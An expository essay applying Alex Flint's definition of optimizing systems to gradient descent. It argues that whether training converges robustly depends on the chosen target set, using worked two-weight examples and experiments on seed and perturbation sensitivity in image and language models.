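# Choosing the target set when judging whether gradient descent converges robustly

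## Optimizing systems and training runs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training is the search for good weights. A computer starts from random weights, measures how badly the network does on a collection of examples (the loss), and changes all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Gradient descent is the usual rule for picking the direction. The order of the examples is usually random too, so programmers supply a number, called the seed, from which the computer generates the run's random choices.

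Two runs that differ only in their seeds tend to finish with unrelated weights and nearly equal loss. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) found no substantial correlation between the weights of language models trained on the same text from different seeds. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the final losses of five seeds of a small language model had a standard deviation of only about 0.0027. The losses are not always so close. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight language models that differed only in seed ended clearly worse than the other five. Even when the losses nearly match, the networks can represent the data differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) compares two trainings of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten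 categories. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. Both networks represent each image as a point on a plane, where images of one category cluster together. One training put the trucks between the cars and the ships, and the other put them between the cars and the horses. Whether these two runs converged to the same place depends on whether the target set is defined by the loss or by the arrangement of the categories.

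Whether gradient descent converges robustly depends on which set of end states is chosen as the target. This choice has some importance in AI safety research, where one well-known account of optimization is based on where a process ends up. According to *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although the danger of powerful AI lies in its ability to optimize its surroundings. Alex Flint offered a semi-formal definition in his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, which writers on the subject were still citing in May 2026.

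### Flint's definition

Flint wanted one concept to cover both a computer solving an equation and a team of people building a house. He defines an optimizing system as a system that tends to evolve towards one of a set of target configurations when it starts anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps tending towards the same target set when something disturbs it along the way.

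In Flint's house example, builders are sealed in a closed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, and the contents of the chamber tend towards an arrangement that includes a house. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again the next day. Flint treats the builders and the bricks as one system and does not look for a part that does the optimizing.

Flint's negative cases show why each part of the definition is there. A bottle cap keeps water in, but the water started there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A satellite pushed out of its orbit follows a new orbit. The universe drifts towards disorder from almost any state, but disordered states make up nearly all possible states, so he counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system at best.

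Flint measures a system's persistence by how many kinds of disturbance it survives and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory may now make the system fail. Any claim of robust convergence therefore has to specify which disturbances it covers.

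### The square root of two

The simplest example in the essay is also an example of gradient descent. A short program holds a current estimate $x$ of the square root of two and tries to lower

$$f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2,$$

which is zero when $x^2 = 2$ and positive everywhere else. The slope of this function is $4x(x^2-2)$. On every pass the program multiplies the slope by a small step size, 0.001, and subtracts the result from the estimate. At a first guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. There the slope is about −3.98, and the estimate rises to about 1.008. The program goes on like this until the slope is practically zero, at 1.41421356.

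Flint is interested in what happens when someone overwrites the estimate in the computer's memory while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer, but this one computes the slope at the new value, continues from there, and still prints the same number at the end. He takes the target set to be the single configuration in which the estimate equals the square root of two, and the basin to be every number the computer can represent.

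Working the example through by hand shows that the program does not always return to $\sqrt{2}$. The function has a second minimum at $-\sqrt{2}$, because squaring removes the sign. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, the program ends at −1.414. If it is overwritten with exactly 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0, which is a local maximum between the two minima. If it is overwritten with 30, every correction overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. At this step size, the program finds the positive root from any value between 0 and about 15.8, and one of the two roots from any nonzero value with absolute value up to about 22.4.

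Flint does not mention the negative root. It doesn't undermine his argument, but it gives the program two plausible target sets. A change of sign mid-run makes the program fail if the target is only $+\sqrt{2}$, but not if the target is any number whose square is two. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* suggests a still wider set, every point where the slope is zero, because the method stops at any of them. These points include peaks and saddle points (low along some directions, high along others) as well as valleys, so a run that stops at 0 would also count as reaching the target.

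### The tree and the billiard balls

Flint allows target sets with many members. His main example is a single tree in a sealed block of soil and air, a hundred metres on each side. The basin contains every arrangement of the atoms that includes a viable tree, even if it is only a seed in the ground. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings permit. Branches and leaves can grow in countless ways, so the target set is very large, but it is a tiny fraction of the arrangements the same atoms could form.

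A young tree that loses a branch will grow into a different final shape, but it will still grow to full size. Even a tree felled at the base can send up a new trunk. The perturbation changes which member of the target set the system reaches, but the system still tends to reach one. Flint treats a ball in a valley with several low points the same way. A push may send the ball to another low point, and the target set contains all the low points.

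Balls bouncing around on a billiard table will, if left alone, come to rest in some arrangement. If someone moves one of them by a few inches while they are in motion, they will probably come to rest in a very different arrangement. Flint concludes that there is no set of target configurations towards which the balls evolve despite perturbations, so the table is not an optimizing system.

The two verdicts are intuitive, but they rest on similar facts. In both cases, a small push partway through leads to a different end state. Flint groups the tree's possible end states under one description, full growth, but compares those of the billiard game ball by ball. The billiard end states could also be grouped, as "all balls at rest", and the table would reach that set after any number of nudges. Flint might reply that this set is too large to be a target, though he doesn't specify how small a target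 set must be.

### From one number to millions of weights

When Flint turns to gradient descent in general, he makes a simplifying assumption: the function to be lowered is convex. A convex function has the shape of a bowl. Pick any two points on its graph, and the straight line between them never passes below the graph. Such a function can have only one lowest value and no higher valleys in which a search could get stuck. The target set is then easy to state. It consists of the physical states of the computer in which the memory holds the location of the lowest point. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains that gradient descent comes with a guarantee of reaching the global optimum only for convex functions, among them the loss of ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data. (The function in the square-root program is not convex: halfway between its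 two lowest points it rises to 4.)

Neural networks fall outside this assumption. To see why, one needs a slightly closer look at training. As Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, sets it out, the starting point is a set of $N$ examples, each an input paired with the right output, and a loss for each example that depends on the weights $\theta$. Training tries to lower the average,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(\theta).$$

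Gradient descent can't learn from an $\ell_n$ that counts mistakes, because a tiny change in the weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. A common substitute for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. It is about 2.30 for a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten categories, and 0 for one that is always right and certain.

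The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. A gradient step moves every weight against its slope:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the counterpart of the 0.001 in the square-root program. With a large training set, computing the exact average at every step would take far too long. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so steps point downhill on average, though any single step may point slightly uphill. One training run in *Through the Looking Glass* has 272,687 steps with a batch size of 16.

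In the language models of *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed fixes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. These correspond to different parts of Flint's definition. New initial weights are a new starting point, while a new data order is more like a long series of small pushes, since it alters every step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two separately and found that either one alone is enough to produce most of the variation in final loss.

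### Why there are many minima

A network with two weights is enough to show how the bowl shape disappears. Let the network multiply its input by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$, and give it a single training example: for the input 1 the right output is 2. With the squared error as loss,

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 w_2 - 2)^2.$$

If the two weights are equal, this is the function in Flint's square-root program. If they can differ, the loss is zero for every pair whose product is two, such as (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 0.5) and (−1, −2). These pairs form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The point (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between (1, 2) and (2, 1), but its product is 2.25 and its loss is 0.0625. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

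Where a run stops on these curves depends on where it started. When the steps are small, each one changes $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ by nearly the same amount, so $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays nearly constant. A run that starts at (1.73, 0) ends near (2, 1), and one that starts at (0, 1.73) ends near (1, 2). Both trained networks double their input, though their weights differ. If 0.5 is then added to the first network's second weight, further training does not return it to (2, 1) but takes it to about (1.75, 1.14), where the product is again two.

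Real networks have far more of this kind of freedom. Their neurons sit in layers, and swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons allows about $10^{158}$ orderings, so every minimum of the loss has many equally good copies elsewhere in weight space. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) covers such changes of weights, their effect on the set of minima, and conserved quantities like the one in the two-weight example. A large network can also fit the same training examples with functions that differ on other inputs, and some minima of its loss may be worse than others.

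### Tree or billiard table

We can apply Flint's test to a training run. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) describe training as repeatedly applying a single map that takes the current weights and that step's random choices and returns the next weights. The state is then the list of weights, and the basin is a set of initial weights. A perturbation is a change to the weights during training, like overwriting the estimate of the square root. We still have to choose the target set.

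If the target set contains every weight setting with low loss, training converges robustly, since a new seed or a mid-run perturbation leads to a different network that performs about equally well. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes and found accuracy largely consistent across seeds, with two outlying runs. Training is not robust if the target is one particular list of weights. When Kwok and colleagues changed as little as a single weight early in a run and kept everything else the same, the run ended in a different minimum with similar performance.

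Whether the two-weight network converges robustly depends on the target set. It fails if the target is the point (2, 1), but passes, for moderate disturbances, if the target is the two curves made up of all weight pairs with product two. Flint's definition requires a target set that is small compared with the basin and the same before and after the disturbance. The point and the curves are both small enough, and the definition has no rule for choosing between them.

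## How a target set groups outcomes

Two training runs almost never end at exactly the same weights, so a claim that they converged to the same place needs a rule for which differences to ignore. Such a rule, called a coarse-graining, is a map $c$ that assigns an outcome $c(\theta)$ to every weight setting $\theta$. Two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ count as the same outcome when $c(\theta) = c(\theta')$. The map might return the weights themselves, which ignores no differences. It might instead return the function that the network computes, or only the loss. Each of these maps sorts the weight settings into classes, with every setting in exactly one class. A target set is one of these classes or a union of several.

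### Membership and agreement

Robust convergence can mean that every run ends in a set $T$ chosen beforehand, or that all runs end in the same class, whichever class that is. Flint's definition uses the first criterion. Experiments that compare seeds often use the second, and the two can give different results. The two image classifiers that placed the trucks differently both belong to the set of networks with a test loss below 1.2, but they place different categories next to each other. Ten runs that all get stuck at the same high loss have the same outcome but end outside the target set.

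Suppose a share $p_k$ of all runs ends in class $k$. Two independent runs then end in the same class with probability

$$A = \sum_k p_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_k .$$

The inequality holds because the shares add up to one, so $A$ is a weighted average of the shares and can't exceed the largest of them. If two runs agree 95% of the time, some class must receive at least 95% of the runs. An experimenter learns which class it is only from the results and should check it on fresh runs. High membership doesn't guarantee high agreement. If half the runs end in one class and half in another, every run is in the union of the two, but a pair of runs agrees only half the time.

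For quantities such as the loss, exact equality is too strict. Treating losses as the same when they differ by less than 0.005 doesn't sort runs into classes, because 2.000 matches 2.004 and 2.004 matches 2.008, but 2.000 does not match 2.008. Fixed bins do sort runs into classes, but they can put nearly equal losses, such as 2.0049 and 2.0051, in different bins. Membership in a set such as "loss below 2.01" avoids comparing runs with each other, although it still needs a cutoff.

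### From identical weights to equal loss

The usual candidates for "the same outcome" form a chain in which each one implies the next:

$$\text{identical weights} \Rightarrow \text{same orbit} \Rightarrow \text{same function} \Rightarrow \text{same outputs on the data} \Rightarrow \text{same loss}.$$

The two-weight network illustrates most of the links. Call its weights $a$ and $b$, so that it computes $f(x) = abx$, and let the right output for the input 1 now be 1 instead of 2. The loss, with a factor of ½ for convenience, is

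$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12 (ab-1)^2 .$$

Identical weights lie in the same orbit because leaving the weights unchanged is a parameter symmetry. Different weights can also lie in the same orbit, as (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) do, because doubling $a$ and halving $b$ turns the first into the second without changing the product.

Weights in the same orbit compute the same function, by the definition of a parameter symmetry. Whether the converse holds depends on which symmetries are allowed. If only rescalings are allowed, which multiply $a$ by some nonzero number and divide $b$ by it, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie in different orbits even though both networks return 0 for every input. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, start from a broader definition, under which any one-to-one map of weight space onto itself is a symmetry if it preserves the function.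 That definition allows a map that swaps (1, 0) with (0, 1) and leaves every other point fixed. Any two settings with the same function would then share an orbit, so "same orbit" would be a separate level from "same function" only if the symmetries were limited to specific kinds, such as neuron swaps and rescalings.

Networks that compute the same function give the same outputs on every input, including the training inputs. But networks with more capacity than they need to fit the training data can give the same outputs on that data and still compute different functions. For example, a network that computes $wx + vx^2$ fits the single example above whenever $w + v = 1$. For the input 2, it returns 2 if $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, but 4 if $w = 0$ and $v = 1$.

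Networks with equal outputs have equal loss if the loss depends only on the outputs and the right answers. Many training methods add a penalty for large weights, and then networks with equal outputs can have different losses. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have the same product, but their sums of squares are 2 and 4.25. Even without a penalty, networks with equal loss can have different outputs. A product of 0 and a product of 2 both give a loss of ½, because one is too low by one and the other is too high by one. For this reason, Nguyen and Montúfar distinguish symmetries of the function from symmetries of the loss. Every symmetry of the function preserves the loss, but some changes to the weights preserve the loss and alter the function.

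"Same connected region of low loss" is another common candidate, but it doesn't fit into this chain. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) define a connected component as a maximal connected subset of a set, so each point belongs to exactly one component. In the two-weight network, the zero-loss curve $ab = 1$ has two components, the positive and the negative branch. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function and lie in the same orbit, since changing both signs leaves the product unchanged. But they are in different components, because any path between them crosses a point where $a = 0$ and the loss is ½. Zhao and colleagues prove that the zero-loss set of a linear network with $l$ layers, square weight matrices and full-rank data matrices has $2^{l-1}$ components, regardless of layer width.

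Two settings in the same region can also compute different functions. The settings with a loss of at most 0.005 are those whose product is between 0.9 and 1.1. The points (1, 0.95) and (1, 1.02) lie in the same region of this set, but they compute different functions and have different losses. The regions also depend on the cutoff. Once it reaches ½, the two branches join at the origin and the low-loss set becomes a single region. Settings with identical weights are always in the same region, and every setting in a region has a loss at or below the cutoff.

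### Why the target has to be small

Let $T$ be a target set and $T'$ a larger set that contains it. Any run that ends in $T$ also ends in $T'$, so the basin of $T'$ contains the basin of $T$, and the process returns to $T'$ after every perturbation from which it returns to $T$. Enlarging the target can therefore make the membership test easier to pass but never harder. Similarly, merging classes of outcomes never separates two runs that already agreed. In the chain above, runs with the same weights compute the same function, and runs that compute the same function have the same loss if there is no weight penalty.

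Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. This rules out using the set of all weight settings as the target. That set would be the best choice if only convergence mattered, since every run reaches it from every start and after every perturbation, even with a learning rate of zero.

The opposite trivial choice is a target containing only the run's exact end state. *Defining optimization* notes that any trajectory can be described as optimizing for the state it ends in. A single deterministic run always passes this test, but varying the starting point or disturbing the run makes it fail, because the new run ends somewhere else. One can avoid this failure by adding each new end state to the target. In the discussion of Flint's essay, a reader pointed out that the target could likewise be defined as all the directions in which a system might fly off when pushed. Flint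 had argued that most systems never settle into a small set after a push, and the reader's point was that this argument depends entirely on the word "small".

The billiard table reaches the target "all balls at rest" after any ordinary nudge. Whether that target is too large depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the positions of the balls, the target includes every state. If it also includes their velocities, each ball contributes four numbers, and the two for velocity must be exactly zero, so the resting states take up no volume. By Flint's definition, the table is then an optimizing system for rest, though not for any particular arrangement.

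A similar argument applies to the satellite. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, observed that a low satellite slowly loses height because of drag from the thin air around it. It therefore tends quite robustly to end up as scorched debris on the ground. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail is inclined to accept cases like these. It considers simple systems that run down to a stable state a dull kind of optimizer and agents the interesting kind.

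### A push to one of two weights

The two-weight network is simple enough to work out completely. Gradient flow is an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On the loss $L = \frac12(ab-1)^2$ it changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot a = -(ab-1)\,b, \qquad \dot b = -(ab-1)\,a .$$

The difference of the squared weights then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-b^2\right) = 2a\dot a - 2b\dot b = -2(ab-1)ab + 2(ab-1)ab = 0 .$$

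Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ exactly constant, while small finite steps keep it nearly constant. The sum of the weights obeys $\frac{d}{dt}(a+b) = -(ab-1)(a+b)$, so it never changes sign. A run that starts with a positive sum therefore ends on the positive branch of $ab = 1$, and a run that starts with a negative sum ends on the negative branch. If the sum starts at exactly zero, the weights converge to (0, 0), where the loss is ½.

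Suppose a run has settled at (1, 1) and someone changes $a$ to 1.1. The product is now 1.1, and the difference of squares has gone from 0 to 0.21. Gradient flow brings the product back to 1 and can't alter the difference. Writing $h$ for the difference, Nguyen and Montúfar solve these two conditions for the end point. For positive weights and a required product of 1, the solution is

$$a^* = \sqrt{\frac{h + \sqrt{h^2+4}}{2}}, \qquad b^* = \frac{1}{a^*} .$$

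With $h = 0.21$ this gives about (1.054, 0.949).

Adding 0.1 to $a$ alone is the same as adding 0.05 to both weights and then moving 0.05 from $b$ to $a$. The common increase raises the product, and gradient flow roughly removes it. The transfer hardly affects the product, so it remains, and the weights end near (1.05, 0.95). These shifts accumulate over repeated pushes. After ten pushes of 0.1 on $a$, each followed by a full recovery, the weights are at about (1.74, 0.57), and their product is still 1.

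With steps of finite size $\eta$, each update multiplies the difference of squares by exactly $1 - \eta^2(ab-1)^2$. For a step size of 0.01, the recovery from (1.1, 1) changes the difference by only about 0.002% in total. (Larger networks have similar constants under gradient flow, but Nguyen and Montúfar found that ordinary training of a small language model preserves them only approximately.)

For four possible target sets, the verdicts are:

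| Target set | Starting points that reach it | After the push to (1.1, 1) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point (1, 1) | Only those with $a = b > 0$ | Ends about 0.07 away | Fails |
| The curve $ab = 1$ | All except the line $a + b = 0$ | Returns to the curve | Passes |
| Loss of at most 0.005 | All except the line $a + b = 0$ | Never leaves the set | Passes |
| The whole plane | All | Never leaves the set | Passes, but the target excludes nothing |

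If the target is low loss, the push to (1.1, 1) doesn't test recovery, because the loss there is exactly 0.005 and the weights are still inside the set. Testing recovery requires a push that takes the weights out of the set, and a larger set requires a larger push. For example, changing $a$ from 1 to 2 raises the loss to ½, and gradient flow then brings the weights to about (1.82, 0.55), where the loss is zero again.

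After a large push, the result can also depend on whether the target set is the whole curve $ab = 1$ or only one of its branches. Changing $b$ to −1.5 at (1, 1) makes the sum of the weights negative, and the run ends at about (−0.74, −1.34). The run has returned to the curve, but not to the positive branch where it started. It does return to the positive branch after any push that leaves the sum positive.

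Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* describes systems that optimize, perhaps strongly, but only along a lower-dimensional part of the state space. In the two-weight network, for example, gradient flow corrects errors in the product of the weights from almost any distance but doesn't correct errors in the difference of their squares.

### What "small" means

Area does not help to choose between the point and the curve, because both have an area of zero. The low-loss set consists of two bands that follow the curve out to infinity, narrowing so slowly that their total area is infinite, like the plane's. One can restrict the plane to a square, but then the fraction that the low-loss set fills depends on the square's size. Settings with a loss of at most 0.005 fill about 3.5% of the square if both weights range from −2 to 2, and about 0.46% if they range from −10 to 10.

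Even when the target region is fixed, the size of a set depends on which variables describe the state. One reader of Flint's essay imagined adding any number of dummy variables that the process resets to zero at every step. Each one makes the basin larger but leaves the target the same size, so the system looks like a more powerful optimizer although it does nothing new of interest. The reader suggested requiring the simplest adequate description of the state, but doubted that this would make all observers agree. Training programs contain many real variables of this kind, such as the memory that holds the current batch of examples and is overwritten at every step.

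Counting the arrangements of atoms doesn't settle the matter either. Another commenter applied this measure to a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. Entropy, which measures how many arrangements fit a description, increases as the spores grow, so far more arrangements contain a grown mushroom than contain soil with spores in it. The grown states would make up nearly all of the basin, and Flint all but disqualifies the universe as a whole for the same fault. His tree example also has this problem, because he compares its target set with all possible arrangements of the atoms, most of which are a haze of gas, instead of only those from which a tree can grow. The problem is less serious for a training run, because the state is the list of weights and doesn't include the heat the computer gives off. Gradient descent does bring widely scattered weights into a thin set.

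A probability distribution is a more natural measure of size, but if a set is small when the system is unlikely to end in it, then a successful optimizer's target is large, because the system nearly always ends there. This puzzle came up in the comments on *bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, a post about how an agent's utility maximization relates to its actual effects on the world.

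Using two distributions resolves the puzzle, one for where the weights would be without training and one for where they are after it. Suppose $a$ and $b$ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. About 2.7% of starting points have a loss of at most 0.005, and after gradient flow essentially all runs do.

The final probability of a set needs its own threshold, in addition to any requirement on how much training increases it, because a system that "tends to" reach its target must do so in most runs. Only 0.18% of starting points lie within 0.1 of (1, 1), and about 14% of runs end there. That is a 75-fold increase, against a 37-fold increase for the low-loss set, yet six runs out of seven miss the disc. Measuring the increase also requires choosing an initial distribution. For neural networks, an obvious candidate is the distribution from which the program draws the initial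 weights, though changing that distribution would change the size of the target. The point and the curve both still have probability zero before training, so comparing them requires giving each some thickness, which can be done in more than one way.

### Attractors, orderings and near misses

Vanessa Kosoy argued in her review of Flint's essay that its definition restates that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, a connection Flint mentions himself. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends to evolve from a wide variety of starting points, and near which it stays when slightly disturbed. Kosoy added that Flint's clause about perturbations is redundant, since a perturbed system that is still in the basin must still tend towards the target.

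Kosoy's point holds whenever the state determines everything that happens next, as it does under gradient flow. The run pushed to (1.1, 1) behaves exactly like a run that began there. The point holds less well in practical training if the state is only the list of weights. Programs commonly lower the learning rate during training, so weights that would have moved a long way at the start may have little time or step size left to recover near the end. Counting the step number as part of the state restores the point, but then weights reached by a late push are in a different state from the same weights at step zero, and the experimenter has to test them separately.

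Flint also wrote that he hadn't found out whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions and not others. Kosoy replied that it does, and that such an attractor is a curve or surface in the state space. Each branch of $ab = 1$ is an example. The standard notion excludes the point (1, 1), since almost no starting points lead to it, but it allows three other target sets: one branch, both branches, or the band of low loss around them. Each of these attracts a wide range of starts, and weights that are disturbed slightly stay in it or return to it.

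Kosoy's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer any environment in a class without being told in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, the definition groups dangerous AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions. Kosoy also thought that a utility function, which grades all states from worse to better, suits agents better than a set that divides states into good and bad.

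Other readers also wanted outcomes to be graded. One described a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible and would speed up from any state, so no state is the destination. Flint agreed that a target set can't handle this, but he worried that any behaviour moves up some ordering of states, so every system would count as an optimizing system unless the ordering had to be simple. The reader who had proposed the "fly off in all directions" target replied that a target set has to be small to mean anything, just as a utility function has to be simple. Flint thought simplicity was the wrong condition because the simplest utility function gives every state the same value, which leaves nothing to correct. He wanted the function to have peaks with large basins.

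Dovetail has tried to build a definition on orderings. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an order on the states is enough to tell whether a trajectory is climbing it. Comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires something extra, such as a probability measure or a utility function. A definition based on orderings therefore still faces a measurement problem, but the quantity to measure is strength instead of size.

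The loss is already a graded measure of this kind, and using it directly removes the need for a cutoff but still coarse-grains the outcomes. Ranking by loss puts (1, 1), (1.054, 0.949) and (−1, −1) in a tie for first place, so the differences between them do not count. Ranking by distance from (1, 1) puts them in three different places and makes gradient flow look like a poor optimizer.

Alex Turner and Rohin Shah discussed a case that falls between using a target set and grading outcomes. Turner was interested in mild optimization, where an AI system picks at random among good enough states instead of seeking the best one. One proposal, quantilization, draws at random from some top fraction of the options, and Turner remarked that the result depends on how one distinguishes states of the world. In the two-weight network, for instance, drawing at random among good weight settings rather than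 among good functions favours the functions that the most weight settings produce.

Shah replied that mild optimization would need a continuous notion of goodness in place of a target set. Turner suggested using the best states as the target set for ordinary optimization and a larger set of good enough states for mild optimization. Shah objected that this treats the target as something built into the AI system, whereas he understood Flint's framework as meant to describe only what a system is observed to do. Turner saw the tension and proposed drawing neighbourhoods of different widths around the optimum, so that a system that fills the world with dogs would count as a dog-maximizer even if it regularly ends up one dog short. Turner was still confused about parts of this and said so.

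The proposal can be made exact for training runs. Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the set of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value. These sets are nested, and in the two-weight network $T_0$ is the curve $ab = 1$. Plotting the share of runs that end in $T_\varepsilon$ against $\varepsilon$ gives the cumulative distribution of the gap between the final loss and its minimum. An experimenter who reports this distribution need not pick a cutoff, and readers can apply their own. In the experiment where three of eight language models ended clearly worse than the rest, the success rate is five in eight with a cutoff between the two groups and eight in eight with a cutoff above both.

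## Returning to the same weights

The strictest target set contains only the weights at which an undisturbed run ends. Other initial weights lead elsewhere, but the basin might still include the weights close to the run's path, in which case training would undo slight disturbances. Several experiments have tested this on networks that differ in one controlled respect.

### Changing one bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) compared how much different sources of randomness make training runs differ. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 a hundred times for each source, varying that source and fixing the others. The sources were the initial weights, the order of the images, their random crops and flips, and tiny differences in the graphics card's arithmetic. All four had nearly the same effect. Whichever one varied,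 two trained networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images.

They then fixed every source of randomness and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the changed and unchanged networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three. Both networks finished at about 90%, but across a hundred such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Changing one weight by this amount had about as much effect as redrawing all the weights.

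With a linear classifier, whose loss is convex, the whole run by contrast stayed extremely close to the original after a one-bit change, and no test prediction changed. Gradient descent can therefore meet even the strictest target when the loss is bowl-shaped. Adding a single hidden layer made the variation in the final loss more than 10,000 times larger.

### Changing the data order

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues had earlier introduced a test called instability analysis in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They train a network up to some step, make two copies, and train both to the end with different data orders and different random distortions of the images. Then they measure the error rate at points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the highest error rate on the line is less than two percentage points above the average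 of the error rates at its two ends, they call the network stable.

At the start of training, only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, was stable. For the larger ones, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. They became stable later in training, after 3% for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and after 20% for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

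Copies made later in training have fewer steps in which to drift apart, and this alone could explain their stability. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained each pair of copies for a full-length run with the learning rate schedule restarted. In the two CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the results were indistinguishable from before. The stability therefore came from the state of the network when it was copied, not from the shorter training time left.

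Summers and Dinneen found no such early turning point. They trained networks identically for 50 of 500 passes, then let the randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness varied from the start, and introducing it later reduced the variation only gradually. The two results are compatible, because networks joined by a straight line of low error can still differ in their weights and accuracy. Stability, as instability analysis defines it, is therefore a weaker property than returning to the same weights.

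### The butterfly experiments

In instability analysis, the copies keep receiving different noise after they split. Kwok and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of a single perturbation. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and perturbed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies to the end with the same batches, the same image distortions and deterministic arithmetic. Without the perturbation, the two copies end up identical, so any difference at the end is due to the perturbation.

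The experiments use two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation points along the gradient of one random batch, so it resembles an extra training step of adjustable length. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers to the weights, scaled in each layer like the random initial weights. The size of each perturbation is expressed as a percentage of the size of the network's initial weights.

At the end they compare the copies in four ways. The simplest is the distance $\|\theta - \theta'\|$ between the two lists of weights. Another is the loss barrier,

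$$B(\theta,\theta') = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big],$$

which is the largest rise of the loss on the straight line between the copies, above what their own losses would suggest. They also compute the barrier again after reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other. Finally, they use a similarity score for the copies' internal representations of test images, called angular CKA. It is 0 when the last hidden layers arrange the images in the same way and $\pi/2$ when the arrangements have nothing in common.

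The main experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At initialization, batch perturbations of 0.01% led to large barriers. Changing a single weight on that scale was enough, although this is a smaller disturbance than the arithmetic noise of ordinary hardware. The same perturbations applied at step 125, only 0.5% of the way through training, caused much smaller barriers, even though the learning rate was still climbing and would not peak until step 500. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% left any barrier.

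The direction of the perturbation hardly mattered at initialization. Later in training, the networks tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. Earlier and larger perturbations made the copies' representations less alike. Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers.

Kwok and colleagues made training less sensitive by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and by using a wider network with fewer layers, but even together these changes did not remove the barriers that appear after a push at initialization. According to the paper's main text, larger batches improve stability and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all the weights) reduces it, but according to its appendix, both effects are the reverse.

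### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from the final CIFAR-100 weights, perturbations of up to 1% left a barrier of 0.00, so fine-tuning was stable by this measure.

However, the weights did not return. A perturbation of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning left the copies 39.4 apart in weight space, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The distance was negligible right after the perturbation, but training amplified it until the small perturbation had almost as large an effect as the big one. In the reverse direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the final distances were between 64 and 71 and the barriers were at most 0.01.

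More pre-training made the image classifiers more stable, but this was not always true of language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five tasks, the most heavily pre-trained version had the largest barriers. On one of these two, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, that version also had the best test accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% against 84% for the least pre-trained one, so its low stability did not mean a poor result. OLMo, an open language model with a billion weights, also became less stable with longer pre-training when the task was school mathematics. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original text that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

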